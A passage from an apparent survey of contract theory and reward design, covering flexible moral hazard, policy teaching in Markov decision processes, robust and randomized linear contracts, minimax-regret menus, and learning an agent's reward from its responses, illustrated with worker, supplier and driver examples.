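| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 7,500 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 165 million | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 10²² | 0.10 |

The flat wage has to compensate the agent only for the average loss, so the principal's costs approach what she would pay if she could see his effort. If the cutoff lies below the average output of someone who does nothing, each further cut in effort increases the risk of punishment by more than the last, so the agent would not gain from a larger cut either.

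These punishments are far more severe than any employer could impose. The mildest in the table lowers the agent's utility by 18.5, which for an agent with logarithmic utility means losing all but about a hundred-millionth of his wealth. Limited liability rules out the scheme, and Azevedo and Wolff assume limited liability partly to ensure that a best contract exists.

The scheme does not work if errors follow Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails. Very low output is then almost as likely with slightly more effort as without it. The ratio Φ/φ therefore grows as the cutoff moves further out, and rarer punishments cost the principal more.

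### An agent who can choose any distribution

A worker who chooses only how hard to work can raise or lower average output, but cannot separately control how likely each result is. A salesperson or fund manager may have much more control. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, let the agent choose any probability distribution over a given range of outputs, each with its own cost. They assume that the cost changes smoothly with the distribution and that shifting probability towards higher output never lowers it.

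With only two outcomes, the probability of success determines the whole distribution, so the agent chooses one number, like the worker at the start of this section. With three outcomes, the agent chooses two. Suppose output can be 0, 50 or 100, and the agent chooses the probability P of at least 50 and the probability Q of 100, at a cost of 20P² + 30Q². The agent is indifferent to risk, and the principal wants P = 1/2 and Q = 1/4.

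At that point, shifting a little probability from an output of 0 to an output of 50 costs the agent 40P = 20 per unit of probability, so the principal must pay 20 more for an output of 50 than for 0. Shifting probability from 50 to 100 costs 60Q = 15, so she must pay 15 more for an output of 100 than for 50. If she paid more for any one outcome, the agent would make it more likely than she wants. The payments for outputs of 0, 50 and 100 must therefore be 0, 20 and 35, or these amounts with the same sum added to each.

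In general, the utility the agent gets from the pay for output x must satisfy

u(w(x)) = c(x) + m

where c(x) is the cost of making x slightly more likely under the intended distribution, and m is the same for every output the agent is meant to produce. Limited liability fixes the lowest possible m. The principal therefore has nothing left to optimise once she has decided which distribution she wants.

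This changes some of the earlier conclusions about hidden effort. The best contract no longer depends on which outputs are good evidence of effort, because the agent can change the odds of any output in any direction. Pay rises with output even without an assumption about likelihood ratios, because if a lower output paid more than a higher one, the agent would save effort and earn more by producing the lower one. The principal can also induce any distribution, whereas in the earlier example no contract could induce steady work if it cost 1.6.

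Simpler contracts don't lower the principal's wage bill, however. Giving the agent more options can only add temptations, so the wage bill for a given distribution of output either stays the same or rises. The principal must still choose among infinitely many distributions, and Georgiadis and colleagues' conditions for the best one are necessary but not always sufficient. In one family of examples with a risk-neutral agent, she should aim for a single certain output if each extra unit is harder to produce than the last, and for a gamble between the highest and lowest outputs if each is easier.

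Georgiadis and colleagues trace the idea to Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 work, better known as an argument for linear pay. In that model, wealth does not affect either party's attitude to risk, and the contracts that induce a given distribution differ only in how well off they leave the agent. Georgiadis and colleagues extend this result to much more general preferences and costs, but the principal must still know the cost of every distribution. Real agents also have less freedom than agents in the model. The payment rule still holds if the agent can make small adjustments around the intended distribution, but not if effort only moves the whole distribution up or down.

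### Flexible agents with hidden types

Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, add hidden types to this model, which brings back the double deviations that made the earlier combined problem difficult. They handle these deviations by specifying what each type would do under every contract on the menu, including those meant for other types. Because the smooth costs determine each of these choices, Castro-Pires and colleagues can state exactly which menus are incentive compatible.

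The hidden action then sometimes stops mattering. If uncertain output costs a risk-neutral agent more to produce than the same average output for certain, the principal can offer a list of output targets, each with a bonus for reaching it. An agent who does less than agreed misses the target, and the principal sees the shortfall. In the supplier example, the principal could pay 16 for at least 9 parts or 14 for at least 7, and nothing for less, as if she controlled production herself. All the rent then comes from the supplier's private knowledge of its cost.

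If uncertain output is easier to produce, the best contracts combine a base payment with a bonus for the highest output, and more productive types choose larger bonuses. Castro-Pires and colleagues find that, under further conditions, two contracts are enough, a flat wage and a pure bonus. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) finds that the contracts on a menu should give equally strong incentives exactly when principals, if they could see the agent's type, would give the less productive type incentives no stronger than those of the more productive type. A principal who offers incentives of different strengths must also restrict the range of outputs that some contracts cover.

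### Counting visits instead of policies

An agent in a Markov decision process with 10 states and 4 actions in each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies. If it can also randomize its actions, it has infinitely many policies. Finding its best policy is still easy, because its payoff depends only on how often it takes each action in each state.

Wu and colleagues use this fact to rewrite the reward design problem. Let m(s, a) be the average number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. These numbers make up the occupancy measure of the policy. With payments x(s, a), the agent's payoff is

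Σ m(s, a)[R(s, a) + x(s, a)]

summed over all states and actions. The agent can choose any numbers that are not negative and satisfy one equation for each state s:

Σₐ m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) m(s′, a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the second sum runs over all earlier states s′ and actions a′. Under the equation, visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from earlier states. For given payments, the payoff and the equations are linear in m, so the agent's problem is a linear program with 40 variables and 10 equations. An eleventh state would quadruple the number of deterministic policies but add only 4 variables.

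In the route example, suppose the driver takes route A half the time. Otherwise he enters B and, at the fork, chooses C or D with equal probability. His occupancy measure is 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B, and 1/4 for each of C and D. Without payments, he gets 5 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 3.5. The probability of choosing C at the fork affects his payoff only if he has entered B, so his payoff contains the product of the probability of entering B and the probability of then choosing C. The occupancy measure replaces that product with a single variable, the frequency of visits to C.

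To recover a policy from the occupancy measure, the agent divides the visits to each state-action pair by the total visits to that state. In states the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. The agent therefore never earns a higher payoff by randomizing than it would with the best deterministic policy.

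The principal also needs only finitely many incentive constraints. A policy is best for the agent if, in every state, the agent cannot gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, checking 30 comparisons is enough to ensure that no other policy, including a random one, is better for the agent.

### Inducing a given policy

If the principal has decided which policy she wants, she can find the cheapest payments with a linear program, as Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) show in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*. The unknowns are the payments x(s, a) and the agent's values V(s). In every state, the intended action must be worth V(s), and no other action may be worth more. Because the policy is fixed, the probability of making each payment is known, and all the constraints are linear.

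In the route example, the principal would again pay a total of 4 for B and C, with at least 2 of it for C.

She could run this program for every deterministic policy and keep the best one she can afford. That means about a million programs with 10 states and more than a trillion with 20.

### Why choosing the policy is hard

The agent takes the payments as given and chooses how often to visit each state. The principal has to consider both the payments and how often the agent visits each state, and the amount she pays is a product of the two, so her problem is no longer linear. Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best policy to induce within a budget is NP-hard. They showed that it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold.

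Suppose a driver passes three side streets, and the principal would like him to make a delivery on each. The detours cost him 6, 5 and 5, and are worth 9, 7 and 7 to her. She has a budget of 10. The first detour offers the most value for money, but if she pays for it she can't afford either of the others and ends up with 9. She does better to pay for the other two, which are together worth 14. With three streets she can check every combination, but with fifty there are about a quadrillion.

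The budget makes this example hard. If she paid out of her own profit and had enough money, she could decide each detour separately and would pay for all three, because each is worth more than it costs. In that case, as in the last section, she should induce the policy with the highest combined reward. If she and the agent discount the future equally, she can find this policy with a linear program no larger than the agent's. Zhang and Parkes attached payments to states instead of actions, and they left open how hard that version is without a budget.

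For the problem with a budget, they wrote a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable X(s, a) is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and exactly one action in each state has the value 1. The main constraints are

- V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)
- V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M[1 − X(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) includes the payments and M is a large constant. When X(s, a) is 1, the two constraints force V(s) to equal Q(s, a), so the chosen action is one of the agent's best. When it is 0, M makes the second constraint irrelevant. Similar constraints keep track of the principal's value and her spending. An extra constraint can require the intended action to beat all others by a small margin, so that she need not rely on the agent to settle ties in her favour.

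With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 such variables. A solver that runs to the end finds the exact best policy and payments, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Approximations with a guarantee

Ben-Porat and colleagues found two classes of problem that are still NP-hard but allow fast approximate solutions. In the first, the states form a tree, so each state can be reached from only one other, and chance affects which branch the agent follows. Without chance, each policy would lead to a single end point, and the principal could compare them.

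Their algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree. At each state, it records the best result the principal can get with each possible budget. Because the cheapest payments leave the agent no better off, the payment needed to induce an action at a state does not depend on what the principal pays later. She can therefore set that payment aside and divide the rest of the budget among the branches that follow.

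The algorithm saves time by dividing the budget into small units and rounding each payment up. If the principal lets it exceed her budget by 5 per cent, it guarantees her at least as much as the best scheme within the original budget. The running time grows as the cube of the required precision, so a smaller overrun takes longer.

In the second class, an action taken in a given state always has the same result and the number of steps is fixed, but several routes may lead to the same state. The tree algorithm does not work here because it could assign the same action a different payment for each route. Ben-Porat and colleagues instead record, for each state, the pairs of payoffs that the agent and principal could get from then on, before any payments. They discard a pair if another is at least as good for both parties and better for at least one.

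In the route example, the pairs are (5, 0) for A, (1, 10) for C and (3, 0) for D, with the driver's payoff first. The algorithm discards D because A is better for the driver and no worse for the principal. When the result of each action is certain, a principal with a budget of B can induce a policy if and only if the agent's payoff from it is at most B below the payoff from the agent's best policy. A budget of 4 is enough to induce C, since 5 − 1 = 4.

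This method gives the exact best answer if all rewards are multiples of some small number ε. Otherwise, over H steps, it may need a budget larger by Hε and may fall short of the best result by Hε. With 5 steps and rewards rounded to the nearest 0.01, each margin is 0.05. Ben-Porat and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated problems, each small enough to check all 100,000 routes, and its results approached the true optimum as ε became smaller. The principal's and agent's rewards were independent in these tests, so the tests do not show how the method would perform when those rewards directly conflict.

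### Small steps with several agents

The problem grows quickly when a principal has several agents and cares about what they do together. Two robots on a grid of 36 squares have 1,296 combinations of positions. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* presents a method that adjusts the payments and the agents' policies together in small steps. Each step moves in the direction that improves the principal's payoff while pushing each agent's policy towards the best response to the current payments.

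Under some smoothness assumptions, the method approaches a stationary point, where no small change offers an immediate improvement. Such a point may be far from the best solution. In one of the paper's examples, the principal can get one agent to change course by paying 1 and another by paying 2. She gains 5 if either changes course and 6 if both do. She does best by paying only the first, for a net gain of 4. But if she starts by paying nothing, a small payment costs her money without changing either agent's behaviour, so paying nothing is also a stationary point.

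The experiments show how much the starting point can matter. Two robots moved around a grid with some risk of slipping sideways, and the principal wanted them to finish at squares worth less to them than their main goal. Every run started with a payment of 2 for each robot, but the starting policies differed between runs.

| Starting policies | Final payments | Principal's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
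| Each robot's best response to the starting payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| The policies best for the principal | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to reach the squares she wanted, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

All three runs converged and came very close to satisfying the condition that the robots respond optimally. A principal who ran only the first would have no sign that payments about twice as large could raise her payoff from almost nothing to nearly 9. She can try many starting points and keep the best result, but the method gives no bound on how much better the result from another starting point might be.

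## Choosing payments when the agent's reward is unknown and has no prior

The manufacturer in the supplier example used the probability of a low cost to decide how many parts to order from a high-cost supplier. If she knows only that the unit cost is 1 or 2, she can still calculate the profit she would make from each type under a given menu. But she has no probabilities with which to average the two profits, so she needs another way to choose a menu.

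The participation and incentive constraints do not contain the prior, so most of the earlier solution still holds. She should order 9 parts from a low-cost supplier, and if she orders q₂ parts from a high-cost one, the low-cost supplier's rent is q₂. Her profit is

- 40.5 − q₂ if the cost is low
- 8q₂ − q₂²/2 if the cost is high

### Two ways to choose an order

Under worst-case design, she picks the order that maximizes the lower of these two profits. The high-cost profit peaks at 32 when q₂ = 8, and the low-cost profit is then 32.5, so she is sure of at least 32. No menu can guarantee more, because 32 is the most she could earn from a high-cost supplier even if she knew its cost. With the known prior, she cut the order to 7 to save rent, but here that saving would raise only the low-cost profit, which is already higher.

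She could instead make her largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret here is the shortfall against what she would earn if she knew the cost, which is 40.5 or 32. If the cost is low, her regret is the rent, q₂. If it is high, her regret is 32 − 8q₂ + q₂²/2, which equals (8 − q₂)²/2. A larger order raises the low-cost regret and lowers the high-cost one, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

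q₂ = (8 − q₂)²/2, or q₂² − 18q₂ + 64 = 0

The solution below 8 is 9 − √17, or about 4.88.

| How she chooses | High-cost order | Profit if cost is low | Profit if cost is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case design | 8 | 32.50 | 32.00 | 8 |
| Known prior of 1/2 | 7 | 33.50 | 31.50 | 7 |
| Smallest largest regret | 4.88 | 35.62 | 27.12 | 4.88 |

Each method gives the order she would choose under some prior. She would choose an order of 8 if she were certain of a high cost, and an order of 4.88 if she put the probability of a low cost at about 0.76.

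Worst-case design suits a manufacturer who must repay a loan of 30 at the end of the month, since the menu that minimises regret might leave her with only 27.12. Minimising regret suits a purchasing manager whose superiors will later learn the supplier's cost and ask how much she overpaid or how much trade she missed.

Worst-case design gives no guidance if one of the possible types is worthless to the principal. Suppose the unit cost might also be 10, which is too high for even the first part to be worth making. Her guaranteed profit is then zero whatever she offers, so by this standard offering no contract is just as good. The regret menu doesn't change, because she would earn nothing from such a supplier even if she knew its cost.

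The best order under regret depends on how she measures the shortfall. If she measures it as a percentage of the full-information profit, the best order is about 5.15, which guarantees her 87 per cent of that profit.

### A share that protects against unknown actions

The principal may also know only some of the agent's possible actions and have no prior over the others. Carroll (2015) studies this case in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, assuming that both parties are risk-neutral and that payments cannot be negative.

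Suppose the employer in the worker example knows only that effort produces an average output of 80 and costs the worker 10. She offers him a share α of output. By making the effort, he would gain 80α − 10. If he does something else instead, he must gain at least as much from it. No action has a negative cost, so his average pay must be at least 80α − 10. For every unit she pays him, she keeps (1 − α)/α, so her average profit is at least

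[(1 − α)/α](80α − 10)

For any known action with average output E and cost c, the same argument guarantees her

(1 − α)(E − c/α) = E + c − αE − c/α

The guarantee is highest when α = √(c/E), where it equals (√E − √c)². If the principal knows several actions, she bases the contract on the one with the largest guarantee.

In the example, the best share is √(10/80), or about 35.4 per cent, which guarantees her about 33.4. She could earn that little if the worker knows a shortcut that costs him nothing and succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. The shortcut would bring him 18.3 on average, the same as he would get from effort after subtracting its cost.

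The earlier contract, which paid 25 for success, guarantees her only 30. If the worker makes the effort, she earns 60 under that contract and 51.7 under the larger share. By choosing the larger share, she gives up 8.3 in that case to raise her guarantee by 3.4.

This result depends on limited liability. If the worker could pay her 70 for the project, she would get 70 whatever he then did with it. The formula also assumes that he does not enjoy any of the unknown actions. If one of them might give him private pleasure worth up to 10, the calculation is the same as if effort cost 20, so the best share rises to a half and the guarantee falls to 20. If the pleasure could be worth 70, as it might be to a worker who can steal the output, no contract guarantees her anything.

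### Why no other contract guarantees more

With only two outcomes, any contract that pays nothing for failure pays a fixed share of output, so a third outcome makes the argument clearer. Suppose the project can also partly succeed, producing 50, and the employer pays 30 for any output of 50 or more. Effort produces 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so the worker's expected gain from it is 24 − 10 = 14. But he might also have a free shortcut that produces 50 with probability 0.47 and otherwise nothing. His expected gain is again about 14, but the employer's is about 9.3.

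Carroll improves such a contract by drawing a straight line on a plot of pay against output. A mark on the plot shows each action's average output and average pay. Because these are averages, every mark falls within the region that the plotted points enclose. The worker will not choose an action that pays him less than he could gain from effort. Among the remaining marks, one leaves the principal with the least.

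Carroll then draws a line through that mark that touches the edge of the region without crossing it. This line is a contract that pays at least as much as the old one for every output, so the worker is sure of at least as much as before. Along the line, her profit rises with his pay, so her guarantee cannot fall. If the line includes a lump sum, she can drop it without affecting his choice, which leaves a fixed share.

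In the example, the linear contract pays the worker 60 per cent of output, or 30 for an output of 50 and 60 for 100. Effort now gains the worker 38, and the principal's guarantee rises from 9.3 to 25.3. The principal can then raise the guarantee to 33.4 by lowering the worker's share to 35.4 per cent.

A menu of contracts would not raise the guarantee, as Carroll also proves.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

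An employer may doubt that her worker has a free shortcut that succeeds half the time. The theorem gives the same result if she allows for only one unknown action, as long as it could be anything. She can also rule out some shortcuts if she knows the least it could cost the worker to produce a given average output. Carroll shows that a fixed share is still best when she knows a limit of this kind. For example, if producing an average output of y costs the worker at least y²/1000, the best share is about 33 per cent, and it guarantees her about 40.8.

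The pessimism is harder to defend when the principal knows more about what happens without effort. Suppose she also knows that an idle worker succeeds 40 per cent of the time at no cost. By the formula, she can guarantee herself 40 by giving the worker no share of output, but only 33.4 by encouraging effort. Under worst-case design, she therefore offers no incentive, even though effort adds 40 to average output at a cost of 10.

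Carroll suggests a less literal reading: people settle for a contract that does reasonably well in a range of rough models. This may explain why simple shares are popular, but it does not justify assuming a fixed share in a model where the principal knows every action. The best share in such a model is usually different, as it was in the worker example, at 25 per cent.

### Drawing the share by lot

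Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, found that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, the principal can do better by choosing the share at random. The agent sees the share before he acts.

Suppose the employer again knows only about effort. She offers 20 per cent with probability 3/7 and 40 per cent with probability 4/7. Let e₁ and e₂ be the worker's average output at each share. At 20 per cent, he gains at most 0.2e₁. Moving to 40 per cent adds at most 0.2e₂ to his gain, because he could have done the same work at the lower share for 0.2e₂ less. At 40 per cent he gains at least 32 − 10 = 22, since he could always make the effort. So 0.2(e₁ + e₂) ≥ 22, and e₁ + e₂ is at least 110. Her average profit is

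(3/7)(0.8e₁) + (4/7)(0.6e₂) ≈ 0.343(e₁ + e₂)

which is at least 37.7, compared with 33.4 for the best fixed share.

The lottery hedges against paying a high share when the worker has a good free shortcut, which wastes money, and against paying a low share when he doesn't, which fails to get him to work.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, solve for the best lottery. Let U(α) be what the worker can gain from known actions at share α. The highest guarantee is the largest value of

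U(α) / [−ln(1 − α)]

In the example, this is about 43.5, 30 per cent more than the best fixed share guarantees. The employer draws a share between zero and 45.6 per cent, with higher shares somewhat more likely. The guarantee is still 43.5 if she also knows that an idle worker succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so she no longer does best by offering nothing.

The case for fixed shares still holds in a weaker form, because Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the principal loses nothing by making each contract in the lottery a share of output. She also doesn't have to commit to the result of the draw. Against the worst set of actions, every share in the range earns her the same, so she has no reason to draw again.

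The lottery's advantage disappears if the worker's options can depend on its result. That seems unlikely if the job determines the options, since drawing lots does not create a shortcut. But a worker who has time to look for a shortcut after learning his share might search for the kind the lottery was meant to guard against.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

The best contract also depends on what the principal doesn't know. If she knows everything except the probabilities behind each action's average value, as in the earlier robustness result of Dütting and colleagues, she can use the ordinary best share. For the worker who can work or idle, that share is 25 per cent, and it guarantees her 60.

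*Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) instead assumes that the principal knows the agent's options but not what the agent thinks will result from them. In one example, output can range from 0 to 160.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 40 |
| Medium | 5 | 80 |
| High | 20 | 120 |

The principal and the agent agree on the average output at each effort level. She thinks output will equal the average exactly, but he may think it varies. If she pays him a fixed share of output, his beliefs about the variation don't matter, because they don't affect his average pay. She needs a share of 3/8 to get high effort, since moving from medium to high effort costs him 15 and adds 40 to output. This leaves her with 75.

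She can do better by paying him only the output above 80. After high effort, he expects at least 40 in pay, which leaves him 20 after his costs. The most he could expect from low effort is also 20, if he thinks output will be 160 with probability 1/4 and otherwise zero. He therefore never strictly prefers low effort. He may choose medium effort, but she believes she would then get 80 and pay nothing. After high effort she gets 120 and pays 40, so she is sure of 80 either way.

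This bonus is risky if the agent believes very high output is possible. If output could reach 250, he might think low effort has a 16 per cent chance of producing it. The bonus would then be worth 27.2 to him on average even with low effort, and the principal might get only 40. A share of 3/8 is then the best contract. Rosenthal proves more generally that a fixed share is best when the range of possible outputs is wide enough, and that neither menus nor lotteries can then raise the guarantee.

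A share works in Carroll's model because it ties the agent's average pay to the principal's profit, and in Rosenthal's because it makes the agent's pay predictable. Rosenthal's result can therefore hold even if the principal values output only as a signal of effort.

### A driver whose preferences are unknown

In the route example, the shop owner knew that road C was worth 1 to the driver, so she could bring him past her shop for 4. Suppose she knows only that it is worth some r between 0 and 2. Route A is still worth 5 to him and road D is worth 3. He passes the shop if r plus the payment is at least 5, so a payment of 5 always suffices. She must hold back at least 3 of it until he takes C, in case C is worth nothing to him. The shop visit is worth 10 to her, so she is sure of keeping 5.

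A payment of 5 also minimises her largest possible regret, which is the profit she loses by not knowing r. She overpays by at most 2, when r = 2. If she offered 4.90, she would lose the visit whenever r was below 0.10, and could miss a profit of almost 5.10.

The two criteria lead to different payments when the visit is worth less to her. If it is worth 5.5, the worst-case criterion still leads to a payment of 5, which guarantees her a profit of 0.5, but a payment of 4.25 minimizes her largest regret. At 4.25, she overpays by 1.25 if r = 2 and misses a profit of nearly 1.25 if r is just below 0.75.

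### Leaving room for error

When the principal has a good but imperfect model of the agent, she can protect herself without planning for such a wide range of preferences. Many different payments lead to the same best policy for the agent. Wu and colleagues propose an interior-point allocation, which lies inside this set of payments instead of at its edge, so a small error in her model does not change what the agent does.

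If C is worth 1 to the driver, a payment of 4 lies at the edge, because he is then indifferent between C and A. With a budget of 5, the owner can offer 5 for C, which makes C better than A by 1 and better than D by 3. The margin of 1 protects her in several ways:

- The driver is no longer indifferent, so she does not depend on how he settles ties.
- She can overestimate how much he values C, or how much he values the payment, by anything less than 1 in total.
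- He will still pass the shop if he accepts any route that is less than 1 worse than his best.

These errors use up the same margin that absorbs carelessness. If C is really worth only 0.4 to him, 0.4 of the margin is left for carelessness.

The margin also helps if the driver chooses at random but favours better routes. Suppose the probability of each route is proportional to e^(2v), where v is the route's value to him. He then passes the shop about 50 per cent of the time with a payment of 4, and about 88 per cent of the time with a payment of 5.

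Raising payments slightly is an old way to break ties, but the principal has to raise the right ones. If she has split the 4 equally between B and C, adding 0.1 to the payment for entering B still leaves the driver indifferent at the fork.

The principal also needs a large enough budget. With exactly 4, she can make C as good as A but not better, so no interior-point allocation leads the driver past her shop. Any larger budget would allow one. Wu and colleagues show that a robust solution exists under mild conditions.

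To compute robust payments for a given policy, the principal can maximise the smallest advantage of the intended actions over the alternatives. This is again a linear program, or a mixed-integer linear program if the principal also chooses the policy. In numerical experiments on several test problems, Wu and colleagues found that their solution was more robust than the standard one and took little more computing time.

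The payments in the model come out of a fixed budget, so a wider margin costs the principal nothing. If she paid out of her own profit, the protection would cost her the extra 1.

### Subsidies for a careless agent

Hu and Tao study that trade-off for a principal who counts payments as a cost. The agent may follow any policy whose total payoff is within ε of its maximum. The principal wants the payment scheme that earns her the most when the agent chooses whichever of these policies is worst for her.

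If the driver can choose among routes at random, the owner cannot rule out mistakes completely. Suppose she pays 4 + y for C. Taking A instead costs him y, so he can take A with probability up to ε/y while staying within ε of his best payoff. D would cost him more and do her no more harm. She keeps 6 − y when he passes the shop and nothing otherwise, so for y above ε she is sure of

(1 − ε/y)(6 − y) = 6 + ε − y − 6ε/y

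This is highest at y = √(6ε), where it equals (√6 − √ε)². The formula has the same form as Carroll's guarantee, because in both problems a larger payment costs the principal more but reduces the harm the agent can do.

If ε = 0.24, she should pay 5.20 for C. The driver then takes A at most 20 per cent of the time, so she is guaranteed at least 0.8 × 4.8 = 3.84, compared with 6 from a driver who makes no mistakes. If he always took the same route, a payment just above 4.24 would be enough to make him choose C, and she would keep almost 5.76.

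Hu and Tao prove that the general problem also reduces to choosing a single number, even with many states. The best subsidies are concentrated on the paths that maximise the combined payoff of the principal and the agent. In this example, that is the path through C. Hu and Tao also bound how much of the combined payoff the agent's mistakes can destroy.

Their result depends on measuring carelessness over the whole journey. If the agent instead tolerates a small loss in each state, the problem becomes intractable under two natural definitions of that tolerance. Under one, the agent's actions may depend on how it reached its current state, so an ordinary policy no longer describes its behaviour. Under the other, finding the best subsidies is NP-hard.

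## Learning the agent's reward from how it responds

The shop owner in the route example paid 5 to be sure of a visit, because she did not know how much the driver valued road C and could choose the payment only once. If the same driver crosses the city every week, she can try smaller payments and watch what he does. She learns something about his reward from each response, but she loses a visit when the payment is too small.

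### Halving the range

Road C is worth between 0 and 2 to the driver, so he needs a payment between 3 and 5 to pass the shop. Suppose C is really worth 1.30 to him, so he needs 3.70. Each week the owner offers the midpoint of the remaining range, then keeps the half that fits his response.

| Trip | Offer for taking C | Driver's choice | Payment he may need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | Passes the shop | 3 to 4 |
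| 2 | 3.50 | Takes A | 3.50 to 4 |
| 3 | 3.75 | Passes the shop | 3.50 to 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.625 | Takes A | 3.625 to 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.6875 | Takes A | 3.6875 to 3.75 |

After five trips the range is only 0.0625 wide, and she can offer 3.75 from then on.

She could not have learned this by watching him without offering anything, because he would have taken A every week whether C was worth 0 or 2 to him. A payment is a known amount, so his response to it shows how strong his preferences are as well as their order. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, contrast the principal's task with training a machine to imitate an expert. Any reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour is enough for the machine, because the engineer can install it, whereas a principal can only add to the reward the agent already has.

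The owner could also ask the driver directly. Zhang and Parkes think this is impractical because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. They also think a principal who cannot make an agent act as the principal wants probably cannot make it fill in a questionnaire.

Halving narrows the range quickly but is expensive. A refusal costs the owner the 6.30 she would have kept by paying exactly 3.70, whereas an accepted offer costs her only the overpayment. Over the five trips she earns 19.25 less than if she had known his reward. Paying 5 every time would have cost her only 6.50, and she needs another 11 trips at 3.75 to make up the difference. She would do better to start at 4.75 and lower the offer by 0.25 a week until he refuses. She would lose one visit, settle on the same 3.75, and earn only 9.05 less over the six trips than if she had known his reward.

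### Ruling out reward functions

When the agent moves through many states, its reward function is a list of numbers, one for each state, and the range of possible payments becomes a region with as many dimensions as there are states. Zhang and Parkes call their method for shrinking this region active indirect elicitation. It is active because the principal changes the payments to create new evidence, and indirect because she learns the agent's preferences from how it responds, without asking. In their model, rewards and payments depend on the state. The principal wants the agent to follow a particular policy, and she knows everything about its decision problem except its rewards.

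1. She writes down the constraints that the agent's behaviour so far places on its rewards.
2. She guesses a reward function that satisfies them, and for which she could afford payments that make her policy the agent's best by a margin of at least ε.
3. She offers those payments. If the agent follows her policy, she stops.
4. If it does something else, the guess was wrong. She adds the constraints implied by the new behaviour and guesses again. If no guess is left, she cannot afford to induce the policy by that margin.

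If the agent follows policy π when the payments are x, its reward R must satisfy, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹(R + x) ≥ 0

where P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities when the agent follows π or always takes a, and I is the identity matrix. The last two factors together give the value of each state under π. The condition therefore means that, from every state, π leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that a leads to. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived it in 2000 for an agent without payments. It is linear in R, so a computer can handle many such conditions at once.

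One response gives the principal a condition for every state and every alternative action, far more than the answer to a typical question would. But this assumes she sees the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it rarely visits. If she sees only some of its trajectories, she has to estimate the rest of the policy.

Each failure rules out the guess and also every reward function close to it, because the payments had a margin of ε and would have worked for those too. The search must therefore end, though it could take absurdly long with badly chosen guesses. With 10 states and 1,000 distinguishable levels of reward in each, there are 10³⁰ combinations to rule out. Zhang and Parkes show that guessing the centre of gravity of the remaining region is much faster. Each failure then removes at least a fraction 1/e of the region's volume, or about 37 per cent. With n states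 and K levels, the number of rounds is at most about

n · ln K / 0.459

which is 150 in this case. The shop owner's method is the one-dimensional version, where the centre is the midpoint and each response removes half.

The exact centre of the region is very hard to compute. Zhang and Parkes instead suggest choosing a guess far from the region's edges, together with payments that leave a wide margin, so that a failure rules out a large block around the guess. For a fixed policy, this only requires solving a linear program.

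If the principal wants the best policy she can afford rather than one particular policy, she keeps searching after a success, because the agent might also accept something better. She keeps track of the best payments found so far and stops when no remaining reward function would allow a noticeable improvement. Each step now requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is much slower.

Zhang and Parkes tested this second version on a simulated child who prefers the park to going straight home from school, and whose parents can offer limited rewards. On grids of up to 16 squares, their preferred guessing method took fewer than seven rounds on average to find the best policy the rewards could induce and confirm that it was the best. They also simulated the first version, with an advertiser trying to influence how a publisher arranged links on a website, and report an average of around 10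 rounds with up to 100 states. Both averages are far below the theoretical limit. However, the simulated agents planned perfectly, never changed their preferences, and never considered how a response might affect later offers.

### Counting the cost of learning

Dogan and colleagues measure how much failed offers reduce a principal's earnings, which the number of rounds does not show. Their principal is like the clinic that pays patients to take their medicine. They use regret, which is how much less she earns than she would if she knew all the average rewards from the start, both the agent's and her own.

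She first offers the highest possible payment for each action in turn, to see once what each is worth to her. After that, she occasionally makes random offers to learn more about the agent. The rest of the time, she picks the action that seems most profitable and offers the least she thinks the agent will accept, plus a safety margin that shrinks as she learns. She can learn only the differences between the agent's rewards, but these are enough to set the payments. If every action were worth 3 more to the patient, he would respond to each offer as before, and she would not need to change what she pays him.

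Dogan and colleagues give a regret bound proportional to √(T log T) over T rounds, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. But the bound seems to need more exploration than their algorithm performs. At its lowest setting, the algorithm makes only about 50 random offers in the first million rounds, and a safety margin based on so few would still be wide. Long horizons are also hard to reach in practice. Their simulated patient takes statins from age 40 to 80, with a new payment every week, which gives only about 2,100 rounds.

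### When the principal sees only outcomes

A principal who cannot see effort has less information to learn from. Dütting and colleagues summarise results that Banghua Zhu and co-authors published in 2023 for this case. In each round, the principal offers a contract, an agent of a randomly drawn type chooses an action, and the principal sees only the outcome. Regret is how much less she earns than she would have earned by always offering the best single contract. All rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

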